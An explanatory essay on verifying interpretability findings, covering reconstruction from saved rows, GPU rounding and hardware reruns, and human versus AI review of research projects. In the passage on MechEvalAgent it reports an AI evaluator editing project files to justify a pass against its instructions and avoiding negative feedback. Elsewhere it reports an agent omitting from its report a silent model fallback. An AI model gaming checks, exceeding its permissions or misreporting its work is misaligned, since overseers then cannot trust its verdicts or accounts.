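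Even the 40% probably reflects a looser check than reconstruction. When Holtdirk and colleagues removed the methods section from the papers, the share of all studies within 0.05 stayed at 24%, and with only the abstract it was 22%. They suggest that the model relied mainly on the claim and the layout of the data. A checker who hardly uses the written method is doing a new analysis, so a mismatch may mean only that she made a different reasonable choice.

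In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) had human analysts repeat the original analyses of published papers. They started with a random sample of 600 papers from 62 journals. According to the abstract in *Nature*, data were available for only 24% of them. The analysts assessed 143 papers, rebuilding the dataset from its sources for some. They reproduced 53.6% of the 143 precisely and 73.5% at least approximately, meaning within 15% of the original effect or 0.05 of the original *p*-value.

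The accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly, groups the results by what was available to the analysts. The counts are fractional because a paper with several claims could partly succeed.

| Materials | Papers | Precise | At least approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 83.2 | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| Authors' data, new code | 22.1 | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Dataset rebuilt from its sources, new code | 39.7 | 11.0% | 38.1% |

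The middle row is the closest to a reconstruction. Its lower rate suggests that written methods often leave out something a new analyst needs. It does not prove that sharing code makes results more accurate, since careful authors may be more likely to share their code, and rerunning the original code repeats any mistakes in it.

Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues (2021), in *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges*, checked 789 numbers in 25 psychology articles whose data an earlier project had judged reusable. At least two people worked on each article, and they counted a difference of 10% or more as major. They could reproduce every number in only nine articles (36%) without the original authors' help, and in 15 (60%) with it.

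The most common problem was an unclear or incomplete description of the analysis, including unexplained averaging steps and unreported exclusions. Typing errors and faulty data files were less common, and in many cases the team never found the cause. Major discrepancies still remained in 37 of the 789 numbers (5%), but none appeared to affect an article's conclusions. The work took a median of seven hours per article.

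An earlier study that Hardwicke also led, *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility* (2018), had similar results at the journal *Cognition*. Of 35 articles with reusable data, the team fully reproduced 11 without help and another 11 with it, but still could not reproduce 64 of 1,324 numbers. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review, cites a more encouraging example from medicine, a study of 37 clinical trials in two journals. Only 17 had shared their data, but the researchers could reproduce 14 of those, again with considerable effort and contact with the authors.

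None of these projects covered interpretability. The final calculation there is often much simpler than a regression in economics, so recomputation should succeed more often if the rows are complete. The tolerances also need to be tighter. A margin of 15% around 62% runs from 52.7% to 71.3%, which includes every summary of the six rows above, even the one with the negative share set to zero. That margin may be acceptable for checking whether a broad conclusion holds, but it would hide the choices that a reconstruction is meant to find.

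### What the rows cannot show

A team may have selected its examples before it saved anything. An earlier study by Choi, for example, found that people disagreed more about sentences containing certain logical words. The study used ChaosNLI, a dataset that drew heavily on two larger collections but took from them only sentence pairs on which exactly three of five people had agreed. Someone could have recomputed the published effect from those rows without finding anything wrong.

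Choi then tested the larger collections without that selection. In all seven comparisons, the effect was slightly in the opposite direction and smaller than the minimum Choi had set in advance as meaningful. The two studies measured disagreement on different scales, so only the direction and rough size of the effects are comparable. Still, the earlier pattern probably depended on how the dataset's creators had chosen the sentences.

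Raw rows sometimes show signs of selection. In the ChaosNLI rows, the most popular answer always received three of the original five votes, which would be odd in a random sample. In the invented experiment, a file of 300 prompts with no clean value below 1 would suggest a hidden cut-off, as would gaps in the ID numbers. A team could remove those gaps by renumbering the prompts after selecting them.

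Rows can also be wrong when the file is intact and the hash matches. In nine runs by Holtdirk and colleagues' AI models, the model saved a test statistic of 15 under the name of a different statistic. The conversion software used that label and calculated an effect of about 40,000 standard deviations. The team found the error because it manually reviewed all effects above 10. A mislabelled value that produced an ordinary-looking effect would have passed that filter, and a checker working from the same rows would have used the same wrong label.

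A faulty intervention can be just as hard to see. Suppose the team replaces the head's output with its average over reference prompts, and by mistake Mary is the right answer in most of them. The average would still carry some information about Mary, so the ablation would remove too little. The rows would contain plausible numbers and the arithmetic would be correct, so the checker could find the fault only by reading the reference prompts, if the team had saved them. Other faults are easier to notice. If the ablation code never ran, the clean and ablated values will be identical in every row. The team can also include a control that overwrites the head's output with an identical copy. If this changes the logits, the code is disturbing something else.

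## What does running the experiment on different hardware show?

A different-hardware reproduction repeats the model runs, which reconstruction does not check. The new rows will rarely match the old ones to the last digit, even if nobody has made a mistake. The checker therefore needs to know how much two correct runs can differ, because only a larger difference is evidence of a mistake.

### Why the numbers change

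Computers round after almost every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores only seven binary digits after the leading one. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which is halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rounding rule rounds it to 256. So (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

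Formats that store more digits have smaller rounding errors. FP16 also has 16 bits but uses ten of them for the digits, and the 32-bit format FP32 uses 23. In FP32, the sum above is correct in either order, but the last digits of other sums, such as 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2, still depend on the order of addition.

Each number that a transformer layer produces is typically a sum of hundreds or thousands of products. A graphics processor (GPU) splits such a sum into pieces and adds them in parallel. A program that carries out one operation on a GPU is called a kernel. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain that the pieces differ between machines because software libraries choose among many kernels according to the type of GPU and the size of the matrices. Some libraries try several settings and keep the fastest.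 Cooper and colleagues ran such a search on three types of NVIDIA GPU and got the same settings on all three for only three of nine matrix sizes. When they repeated the search on a single GPU, one of the nine choices changed.

The arithmetic also varies between GPU generations. Recent NVIDIA GPUs do most matrix multiplication in specialised units called tensor cores, and NVIDIA does not document how these round intermediate results. Tensor cores can also process 32-bit numbers in a format called TF32, which keeps only ten bits of each number's mantissa. A researcher who asks for 32-bit precision may therefore get less unless she turns TF32 off.

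The order of addition can change even if the type of GPU stays the same. The batch size, the number of prompts the GPU processes together, affects the size of the matrices and so the choice of kernel. When a model runs on several GPUs, they divide the sums between them and combine the parts afterwards. A team that reports only "one A100 GPU" omits the batch size and precision, which also affect the results.

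### How far apart correct runs can be

The differences are easiest to see in long answers. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. Their 12 set-ups combined two GPU types (NVIDIA's A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The models always chose the highest-scoring next token (greedy decoding), so there was no deliberate randomness. The team repeated the tests in bfloat16, FP16 and FP32.

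One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. The abstract describes the first figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which is an understatement, because a standard deviation of 9.15 points across 12 results means that the best and worst set-ups were at least 17 points apart. With only 30 problems, each one counted for 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point in bfloat16 and 0.1 in FP32.

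Accuracy doesn't reflect most of the changes, because two different chains of reasoning can reach the same answer. The model's text diverged at some point on more than 90% of the 500 problems in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Yuan and colleagues show how one divergence began. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two texts differed from that word on.

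In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities. They ran four models in bfloat16 on four types of device, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei, using a single device for each run. They batched each of ten test questions with 1 to 15 others and ran each configuration 50 times. They compared runs only up to the first token at which any diverged, so the runs being compared always had the same preceding text.

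About 90% of the probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, while roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. Almost all of the larger changes affected tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The logits varied by similar amounts for all tokens, but the conversion from logits to probabilities flattens changes near 0 and 1. If only two answers are plausible and the first has probability $p$, a small shift $\delta$ in the logit difference changes its probability by about

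$$p(1-p)\,\delta$$

A shift of 0.06 therefore moves a probability of 50% by 1.5 percentage points but a probability of 99% by only 0.06 percentage points. Logit differences, which most small interpretability results use, show the full shift even when the model is almost certain of its answer.

Fu and colleagues measured how much each device's results varied as the other questions in the batch changed, and found nearly the same amount of variation on all four devices. This does not show that the devices agreed with one another.

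Fu and colleagues also found more variation with larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. Both patterns may be real, because the studies made different comparisons. Yuan and colleagues varied the number of GPUs at each batch size, while Fu and colleagues varied the other prompts in the batch on one device. Until someone resolves this, the safest course is to keep the batch size constant and report it.

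Cooper and colleagues ran three models on NVIDIA's A100, L40S and H100 GPUs and measured the difference between the logits of the two most likely tokens. In bfloat16, switching GPU type shifted that difference by a median of 0.063. With LayerCast, a method by Yuan and colleagues that stores the weights in bfloat16 but calculates in FP32, the median shift was between 0.00002 and 0.00004. Depending on the model and benchmark, at least two of the three GPUs produced different text on 31% to 100% of problems in bfloat16, and on at most 0.51% with LayerCast.

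Cooper and colleagues then removed the differences from the linear layers, the multiplications by weight matrices that make up most of a transformer's computation. Their kernels avoid the tensor cores, use settings fixed in advance, and add the pieces of each sum in an order that depends only on the size of the matrices. In seven test cases, all three GPUs gave bit-identical results. In full runs, they produced the same text on every problem except one, where two tokens tied exactly on the H100 but not on the other GPUs. The team traced this to the attention calculation in the model's first layer, which their method does not change. This exception matters for interpretability research because experiments like the invented team's intervene on attention heads.

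### Robust and fragile results

Suppose that on a new machine every logit difference in the invented team's six-row file shifts by up to 0.03. The clean values add up to 15.0 and the ablated values to 5.7, so each total can move by up to 6 × 0.03 = 0.18. The 62% moves furthest when the two totals shift in opposite directions:

$$1-\frac{5.7+0.18}{15.0-0.18}\approx 60.3\%\qquad\qquad 1-\frac{5.7-0.18}{15.0+0.18}\approx 63.6\%$$

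Real shifts usually go in both directions and partly cancel. If each shift were equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.03 and 0.03, the 62% would typically change by about 0.3 percentage points.

The 0.03 is an invented figure, about half the median shift that Cooper and colleagues measured in bfloat16. If every value shifted by 0.063, the 62% could, in the worst case, end up anywhere from 58.4% to 65.4%. With shifts as small as those they measured in 32-bit precision, it would change by at most about 0.002 points. GPT-2 small is small enough to run easily in 32-bit precision, so the invented team has little reason to accept the larger error.

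Other summaries of the same six rows are more or less sensitive.

| Quantity | Original value | Range if each logit difference shifts by up to 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means | 62.0% | 60.3% to 63.6% |
| Median share lost | 55.0% | 53.8% to 56.5% |
| Mean of shares lost | 65.8% | 60.9% to 70.7% |
| Prompts where the ablated model still prefers the right name | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The range of the mean of shares is about three times as wide as that of the ratio of means, because dividing by the two small clean values magnifies any error in them. A team that reports the mean of shares should expect more disagreement between machines.

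The count in the last row is stable because no prompt in the file is close to a tie. If the logits for Mary and John differed by only 0.02 on some prompt, a shift of 0.03 could reverse the model's answer. One reversal among several hundred prompts would hardly affect the accuracy, but it could undermine a claim that relies on that prompt as an example.

Long generations are fragile because they contain many chances for a reversal. Cooper and colleagues found that about 1% of the tokens in their models' answers had a gap of less than 0.1 between the two leading candidates. If each token has a probability $p$ of changing, the probability that a text of $L$ tokens diverges somewhere is

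$$1-(1-p)^L$$

Their bfloat16 figures imply a $p$ of roughly 0.3%, which is the chance that a one-token answer changes. A 300-token answer would then diverge about 59% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 95%. The formula is only approximate, and its predictions were typically 1.5 times the measured rates in the cases that Cooper and colleagues checked. They also found no level of precision at which reversals stop altogether, but cutting the rounding error tenfold makes reversals about ten times rarer.

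Hardware differences affect experiments that ablate a component and then examine what the model writes. If the researcher generates the unmodified text on one machine and the ablated text on another, the two may differ even if the ablation had no effect. Generating both on each machine shows how much of the difference comes from the hardware.

Changing hardware can just as easily change which parts belong to a circuit when membership depends on a cut-off. Suppose a team includes every head whose ablation lowers the logit difference by at least 5%. If ablating a head lowers it by 5.1% on one machine and 4.9% on another, the head belongs to the circuit only on the first machine, although its measured effect barely changed. In searches that add or remove parts one at a time, an early change like this can also affect later choices.

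Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, saw a similar effect with lists of activations. Their method checks whether a company that runs a model for its customers is using the model it promised. It records the 128 largest activations in the final layer and compares them with the 128 largest in a rerun. Up to 15 of the 128 differed in tests with different types and numbers of GPUs, and up to 25 differed in tests with different software for the attention calculation. The median differences were about a tenth as large. Values just inside the top 128 had swapped places with values just outside it. A team can reduce the problem for circuits by publishing the score of every head, so that a checker can compare the scores and see which heads are near the cut-off.

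Retraining a model is likely to magnify small differences much further, because each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one. Fu and colleagues cite earlier research in which training a convolutional network several times with identical settings gave substantially different weights and outputs. Higher precision reduced the differences but didn't remove them. A claim about one numbered head therefore applies to one particular set of weights, and a retrained model might do the same job with a different head.

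The same concern applies to sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained on a model's activations to separate them into simpler features. A feature with a given number in one autoencoder may have no exact counterpart in another trained on different hardware. This is an inference from results for other networks, not a measurement of autoencoders, but it is still a good reason for the original team to publish its trained autoencoder and for the checker to use it. A checker who trains a new one changes more than the hardware, so her work is a replication.

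### A protocol for the comparison

The following procedure combines precautions from these studies and is not an established standard. The team first measures how much its own results vary on the original machine. Repeating the run may show no variation, since a single GPU usually gives identical results when nothing else changes. The team therefore varies settings that should not affect the results, such as the batch size, the order of the prompts and which prompts share a batch. Suppose the invented team does this ten times and no logit difference changes by more than 0.02.

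The team then sets its tolerance before anyone sees results from the second machine. It might allow 0.03 for each logit difference, which leaves some room for the change of hardware, and 2 percentage points for the 62%. The 2-point tolerance is based on the worst-case calculation above, which gave a change of at most 1.7 points.

A tolerance also has to be tight enough to reject a faulty run. The team can test this on the first machine by ablating a neighbouring head or changing a word in the prompts, then checking that the resulting rows fall outside the tolerance. Ong and colleagues made this kind of comparison by counting how many of the 128 recorded activations differed in their floating-point exponent. They rejected a run if more than 38 did. Correct reruns had at most 28 mismatches, while runs with an altered prompt had at least 67 and runs with a different model had at least 125.

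Ong and colleagues chose their thresholds after examining the errors in their own tests, so the apparently perfect separation might be less clean on new data. They also warn that their method would have trouble detecting slight fine-tuning or a minor change to the prompt. Agreement between rows is therefore weak evidence that two teams used exactly the same weights, and comparing hashes of the weight files is a better test.

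Only the hardware should change in the second run, while the weights, prompts, code, software versions, batch size and precision stay the same. Prompts can change by accident. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2, one of the models that Cooper and colleagues tested, inserts the current date. When their test runs extended over two days, the model received different prompts on different GPUs, and up to 37.6% of problems appeared to show a hardware effect that was not there. They fixed the date in all the results they reported. Saving the exact tokens the model receives and comparing them first would expose this kind of mistake. Some software changes are unavoidable, since a processor from another manufacturer usually needs different kernels and libraries. The report should then say that both the hardware and the software changed.

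The checker next compares the two files row by row, because large errors can cancel out in an average. If one prompt's ablated value rose by 0.4 on the new machine and another's fell by 0.4, the team's ratio of means would still be exactly 62%. But both rows would be far outside the tolerance, so the checker would know to look for a cause. She also checks the direction of the differences. Rounding normally pushes some rows up and others down, so a shift in the same direction on nearly every row suggests something else has changed.

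If some rows exceed the tolerance, she can repeat both runs in FP32 with TF32 turned off. Cooper and colleagues found that calculating in 32 bits made the gap between GPUs more than a thousand times smaller. A difference that shrinks like this probably came from rounding. If it stays about the same size, a different prompt, setting or software version is more likely the cause.

Finally, she recalculates the reported result from the new rows and checks whether the conclusion still holds. The report should give this outcome as well as that of the row comparison, because the two can differ. If the conclusion changes even though every row is within the tolerance, it was too close to a cut-off to be reliable. If it holds but some rows do not match, someone needs to explain those rows before relying on the result.

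### A model report from physiology

A good example of such a report comes from outside interpretability. Pulse is an open-source program that simulates the human body, including the heart and lungs, and the effects of a ventilator. In *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026), Nanini, Wiedemann and colleagues ran it 1,280 times with different patients and settings to find where its results become unreliable. They gave each run up to four warning flags, for rejected settings, failed calculations, physiologically implausible results, and results that had not settled by the end of the run.

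The team ran the full set twice on a laptop with an Intel processor. A co-author then ran it again on a computer with an AMD processor, which took about 23 hours. The four flags matched on all 1,280 runs, and every measurement of the simulated patients' final state was identical to the last bit. Three statistics comparing male and female patients differed by about 10⁻¹⁴, but the list of statistically significant differences between the sexes stayed the same.

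Reporting each level separately shows where the small discrepancy arose. The measurements were identical but the statistics computed from them differed, so the rounding must have happened in the statistical analysis, not in the simulation. Reporting only that the results "agreed to 10⁻¹⁴" would have hidden this.

Nanini and colleagues also make clear that little changed between the two computers. Both had x86-64 processors and ran the simulator from the same Docker image, a package that contains a program and the software it needs. The second computer used a different operating system for the surrounding Python code, but the simulator ran under Linux on both. A co-author did the rerun, so it was not a strictly independent check.

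The team also repeated a pilot set of 22 runs on a laptop with an Apple processor. The flags matched, but the results differed by up to 2.9 × 10⁻⁹. The Docker image had no version for Apple's type of processor, so the laptop had to emulate an x86-64 processor. Nanini and colleagues therefore do not count this as a test of whether Pulse gives the same results on a different processor family.

Interpretability researchers should copy the structure of this report but not expect as much agreement. Each Pulse simulation runs on an ordinary processor as a single sequence of steps, which avoids the parallel sums that make GPU results vary. Identical rows from a language model run in bfloat16 on two types of GPU would be surprising, and might even suggest that the second run had loaded saved results from the first.

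### What agreement rules out

When results from two computers agree within the tolerance, a machine fault is an unlikely explanation, because a defective or overloaded computer is unlikely to produce the same errors as a different one. In the Pulse study, 20 of the 1,280 simulations failed to finish, all of them with the male patient, and the same 20 failed on the second computer. The failures therefore came from the program and its inputs. Without the second computer, a reader might have suspected the laptop, because the team had reduced the number of simultaneous runs partway through to keep it cool. Further tests linked the failures to the simulated patient's blood volume.

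Agreement between machines is also evidence that the result doesn't depend on a hidden feature of the original environment. The AI agent whose code fell back to GPT-2 medium would have produced completely different rows on a machine where its first choice of model loaded. But a second machine with the same faulty installation would also have fallen back to GPT-2 medium, so agreement doesn't rule out such a dependence. Copying the whole software environment, as the Pulse team did, makes it easier to isolate the effect of the hardware but also copies any faults.

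Agreement also makes a third explanation unlikely, that the conclusion depends on rounding. Of the three, only this one really needs a different type of processor to test, because a second machine of the same type would expose most faults in the first machine or its set-up.

Running the same code on different hardware does not reveal errors in the code. Nanini and colleagues found a small error when they read Pulse's source code. A formula for the energy that the male body uses at rest contains the number 88.632 instead of the published 88.362, apparently because someone swapped two digits. Every computer that runs this version of Pulse uses the wrong number, so comparing results between computers would not expose it. The effect was only 0.015%, but a bug that ablates the wrong attention head would go undetected in the same way.

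Running the experiment on different hardware also wouldn't reveal badly chosen prompts or a wrong explanation. The team says that its head copies the right name to the end of the sentence, but a head that suppressed the wrong name could also produce a 62% fall in the logit difference. Repeating the measurement on a second machine wouldn't show which explanation is right.

Running the experiment on different hardware cannot find most of the errors likely to make a small result wrong, so a critic could conclude that the check is pointless. Most wrong results would pass, so a pass should raise confidence in the claim only slightly, by the same Bayesian reasoning that applies to reconstruction. It is also easy to predict from the studies above that changing the GPU will hardly matter for a large effect on one-token answers, calculated in FP32.

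Rerunning a small experiment on different hardware takes little work, and much of that work is recording settings that the team should record anyway. Although a pass is not informative, a failure would show that the reported number depends on something the team did not know about.

Reproducing a result on different hardware also makes later disagreements easier to interpret. If another laboratory then gets a different figure with new prompts on its own GPUs, the GPUs are less likely to be the cause, and both teams can concentrate on the prompts and the code.

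Running the experiment on different hardware is more useful for some claims than for others. If the result depends on long generated texts, a cut-off or a few near ties, the team should compare hardware before running any test that takes more work, because the result may not hold on a different processor. If the result depends on a large average effect in FP32 and the team has time for only one more experiment, trying new prompts would be more useful than trying a new processor.

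## What does an independent human reviewer add?

An independent reviewer can judge questions that reconstruction and reruns leave open, such as whether the invented team's prompts suit its claim and whether the finding matters. But most real reviewers have some stake in a result, so readers need to know how independent a particular reviewer is.

### Five kinds of independence

| Independent of | What can go wrong otherwise | A safeguard |
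|---|---|---|
| The authors | The reviewer shares their assumptions, or hesitates to criticise them | Someone outside the team chooses the reviewer |
| Their code | One bug gives both people the same wrong answer | The reviewer rewrites the ablation and the analysis |
| Their expected answer | She stops looking for mistakes as soon as she gets 62% | She records her own figure before seeing theirs |
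| Their incentives | She gains if the result stands | She declares her interests, and the review appears whatever its verdict |
| The AI model that did the work | The same model repeats its own habits and blind spots | A person or a different model does the review |

A reviewer can be independent in some ways but not others. A friend of the team who writes new code without knowing the 62% result is independent of the original code and answer but not of the team. A rival may share none of the team's assumptions but gain from finding a fault.

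Bai and colleagues had an agent rerun each experiment without seeing the original report. The agent was the same AI model in a fresh session, so a tendency of the model could have affected both runs. A separate agent looked for signs that the repeat had drawn on memorised or outside information. This check can detect copying, but not a poor choice that the model makes every time.

Expert reviewers are often less independent, because the people who best understand a narrow claim have usually worked on the same question, and many already have their own answer.

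### What to give the reviewer, and in what order

The field has no agreed order for a review, so the sequence below is a suggestion. It draws on the steps Lan and colleagues list for auditing activation patching, and adds the precaution of holding back the results.

1. The claim and the written method, without results. The reviewer notes what else could produce a positive result and what evidence would tell the explanations apart.
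2. The prompts, including any reference prompts, and the raw rows. She reads a sample of prompts and recomputes the main figure.
3. The code, the exact model version and a machine to run them on. She checks that the ablation matches the description, and reruns part of the experiment.
4. The full report. She compares its wording with her own notes and figures.
5. The team's search for earlier work, after she has made a short search herself.

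The reviewer should try without the authors' help before asking them questions. She should still give them a chance to respond before she publishes, since she may have misread something.

The choice of measure deserves early attention. Lan and colleagues describe an imaginary audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short patient descriptions. The auditors inspect the prompts, rerun part of the experiment and obtain similar results. They notice only afterwards that the study scored each component solely by the probability of the answer "urgent". When they recompute the scores as logit differences between "urgent" and "not urgent", several components that had looked important have almost no effect or a negative one. The auditors would have saved some work by checking the measure before the rerun, which is the order in Lan and colleagues' general list.

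### Thirty projects checked by people and by an AI

Bai and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of human and automated review in interpretability. They built MechEvalAgent, an automated evaluator based on Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent), and applied it to three groups of ten projects. In the first group, an AI research agent had repeated published studies. In the second, the agent had explored open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The third group contained code repositories from human researchers' published work.

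The evaluator read each project's plan, code and report, ran the code, and filled in a pass-or-fail checklist. The checklist covered coherence (whether the conclusions follow from the results), reproducibility, and generalisability (whether the finding holds for at least one new example or model). Human experts also ran the code and used the same checklist and instructions.

Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. The reproducibility failures are less serious than they sound, because the items include whether every block of code runs without error and whether any block duplicates another. The research agent often hit an error early and fixed it in a later block, so a project could fail an item even if its final figure was correct. The most common coherence failure, which is more worrying, was not reporting suitable error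 bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for key results. All 20 of the agent's projects and four of the ten human repositories failed in this way.

The human experts found 87 problems. The automated evaluator found 67 of these and missed the other 20, but it also found 51 that the experts had not. The exact counts may be unreliable, because an appendix gives a per-project average that implies about 137 extra findings from the evaluator, not 51.

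Taking the main counts at face value, the two kinds of review found 138 different problems between them. The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many both missed, by a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If the human experts and the evaluator found problems independently of each other, the total would be about

$$\frac{87\times 118}{67}\approx 153$$

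which leaves about 15 that neither found. The true number could be higher, because a problem that is hard for a person to see may also be hard for an AI. It could also be lower, because some of the 51 extra findings may be false alarms or differences of interpretation. The evaluator and the experts agreed on the item about duplicated code in only 30–40% of cases.

Overall agreement between the evaluator and the experts was above 80%. Bai and colleagues also tested a version of the evaluator that saw only the final report and another that saw the code but could not run it. Agreement fell to about 45% on average, and they take this as evidence that a reviewer needs to run the experiment.

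Agreement rates are hard to interpret when most items pass. The full version of MechEvalAgent passed about three quarters of the items, and the humans reported fewer problems than it did. If each problem corresponds to one failed item, the humans passed roughly 82%, so an evaluator that passed everything would have agreed with them about as often as MechEvalAgent did. The 67 problems that both reported are therefore better evidence than the agreement rate that MechEvalAgent works. The two restricted versions scored badly partly because they failed too many items. Their 45% agreement shows that they gave unreliable verdicts without running the code, but it does not measure how many real problems they could have found.

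The comparison also favoured the automated evaluator in one respect, because it ran three times while each human expert made one pass. Bai and colleagues counted an item as failed if any of the three runs failed it. When they instead required at least two runs to fail an item, agreement with the experts rose to 89.4%.

The human reviews took 2.2 hours per project on average, ranging from one hour for the repeated studies to 3.35 hours for the human repositories. The evaluator usually took less than 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human's.

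The study's main weakness is that all three human experts co-wrote the paper. They were judging a tool they had helped create, and they rated the quality of its assessments above 4.7 out of 5. Only one expert reviewed each project, so the study can't show how often two experts would have agreed, or whether a second person would have caught many of the 51 extra problems.

Evidence from peer review suggests that a second expert would often have disagreed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments in which NeurIPS, a large AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of them. Accepting a paper is a broader judgement than marking a checklist item, but one reviewer's verdict still leaves considerable doubt.

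### What people catch and what they miss

The human experts' best finding was the mislabelled +0.13 in the multilingual project, a figure for translation that the agent had presented as an average over the whole task. Rerunning the code would have reproduced the number without revealing the mistake. To find it, a reviewer had to compare what the number measured with how the text described it. Bai and colleagues say that the 20 problems found only by people involved this kind of judgement about interpretation and scope.

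Human reviewers did less well with details that were hard to find in the code, such as the 20-example cut in the acronym project. In a project on unanswerable questions, the agent claimed that its circuit was important, but ablating the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. The automated evaluator cited this figure as a contradiction. The human reviewers wrote only that the justification was insufficient, which was correct but gave the author little to act on.

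A human reviewer can also find a real problem and misjudge its cause. In the project on uncertainty, the experts criticised the agent for choosing GPT-2 medium without justification, but the fallback line in the code had switched to that model. The agent's mistake was leaving the switch out of its report. A reviewer who had read the code before the report would probably have criticised that omission instead.

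Automated reviewers need supervision too. In early runs by Bai and colleagues, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. They restricted its access to the files and monitored changes, but still saw it alter code it was supposed to copy exactly. They also report that it tended to avoid giving negative feedback when a checklist item was ambiguous.

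They recommend that automated tools check whether code runs and matches the reported numbers, and that people judge novelty, contribution and framing. The first half of this advice follows from their results, but the second rests more on earlier research because their checklist has no item about whether a finding is new.

### When people and AI judges disagree

A second comparison used more human judges per project. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) present an AI system for research on the mechanisms inside AI models. They gave the central claims of 16 recent papers to this system, to Claude Code and to an earlier system called AI Scientist. None of the systems had access to the original papers or their code. The paper calls these attempts reproductions, but they were replications with new implementations.

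Three human experts and two AI models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored all 48 attempts with the same rubric, which covered the data, experimental design, execution and analysis. Among other things, they checked whether the system had intervened on the model or relied on correlations, and whether it had substituted a smaller dataset without saying so.

All the judges ranked Mechanist first overall, but its lead was larger in the human scores than in the AI scores. The human experts scored it about 9 to 13 percentage points above Claude Code on each part of the rubric, and 31 to 38 points above AI Scientist. They also ranked it first in all nine research topics, while the AI scores put it first in only five. AI judges may therefore be good enough to rank systems overall but less dependable for a single topic, and even less dependable for a single result.

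Wang, Fang and colleagues suggest that the human experts were more sensitive to subtle errors in method. This is plausible, but a larger gap is not necessarily more accurate. Human judges who expected one system to do well could produce the same gap, so it matters whether they knew which system had made each attempt. A stronger test would be to plant known errors in some attempts and count how many each judge found.

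Kirgis and colleagues used reviewers who knew the questions unusually well. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the "personas" that language models adopt and the other on detecting when tabular data has changed in character. The agent had six days, a generous computing budget and web access to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

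The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. The agent had completed all the engineering and supplied code to reproduce every result, and the faults were not in how it ran the experiments. But in the study of tables, it had tried a few of the model's internal signals, found that they did not work, and concluded that no useful internal signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". The reviewer of the other paper objected that the agent appeared to have hand-picked the personality traits it studied. A reconstruction or a rerun could confirm all the numbers in such a paper without resolving either objection.

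AI reviewers had raised many of the same points when the agent asked them to comment on its drafts. One described the traits as "hand-picked". The human experts treated such faults as decisive, whereas the AI reviewers listed them among many minor comments and usually recommended only a weak rejection. The agent responded to the AI reviews by adding caveats. In this case, the human reviewers mainly helped by identifying which faults were fatal. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were poor, so the AI reviewers' refusal to accept them does not show that these reviewers can tell good research from bad.

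These human reviewers were far from independent. They had spent months on their own answers, knew that an AI had written the papers, and were co-authors of the study. The paper also discloses that some members of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. However, the reviewers gave reasons, which readers can judge without trusting the reviewers. For example, readers can see for themselves that a few failed signals cannot rule out all others. A score such as 1 out of 6 from the same reviewers, without reasons, would deserve much less weight.

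### Reviews published alongside a paper

Conference reviews usually appear too late to influence a paper's first readers, and many never appear. By contrast, invited comments and replications accompanied some early papers in Transformer Circuits, the online series where Anthropic's researchers publish much of their interpretability work.

A fuller example from 2026 is *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write. The paper under review claims that a language model stores intermediate steps of its reasoning in a shared internal space, much like working memory. It also presents the J-Lens, a tool for reading that space. For a given activation, the J-Lens estimates which words would become more likely, now or later in the text, if that activation were slightly stronger.

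The reviewer divided the paper into four claims and judged each separately. They accepted that the shared space exists and that the J-Lens finds it better than an older tool. They were partly persuaded that the J-Lens will be useful for investigating odd behaviour in models, and took no strong position on whether the space resembles the "global workspace" that some theories of human consciousness describe. Separate judgments are more informative than a single verdict because a reader can accept the measurement without accepting the global workspace analogy.

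For each main piece of evidence, the reviewer looked for a simpler explanation. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave the model prompts such as "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". When they replaced the model's internal representation of France with that of another country, the answer changed to match. This suggests that the model first works out "France" and then "Paris". But the model might instead combine a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city and reach "Paris" in one step. In that case, replacing "France" and replacing "Paris" should work about equally well. In Anthropic's data, replacing "France" worked much better in the relevant layers, so the reviewer thought the one-step explanation unlikely.

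The reviewer and two junior researchers then repeated several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another developer. They built their own implementation of the J-Lens and made new test datasets.

| Experiment | Outcome on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated |
| Recognising misspelled words | Replicated |
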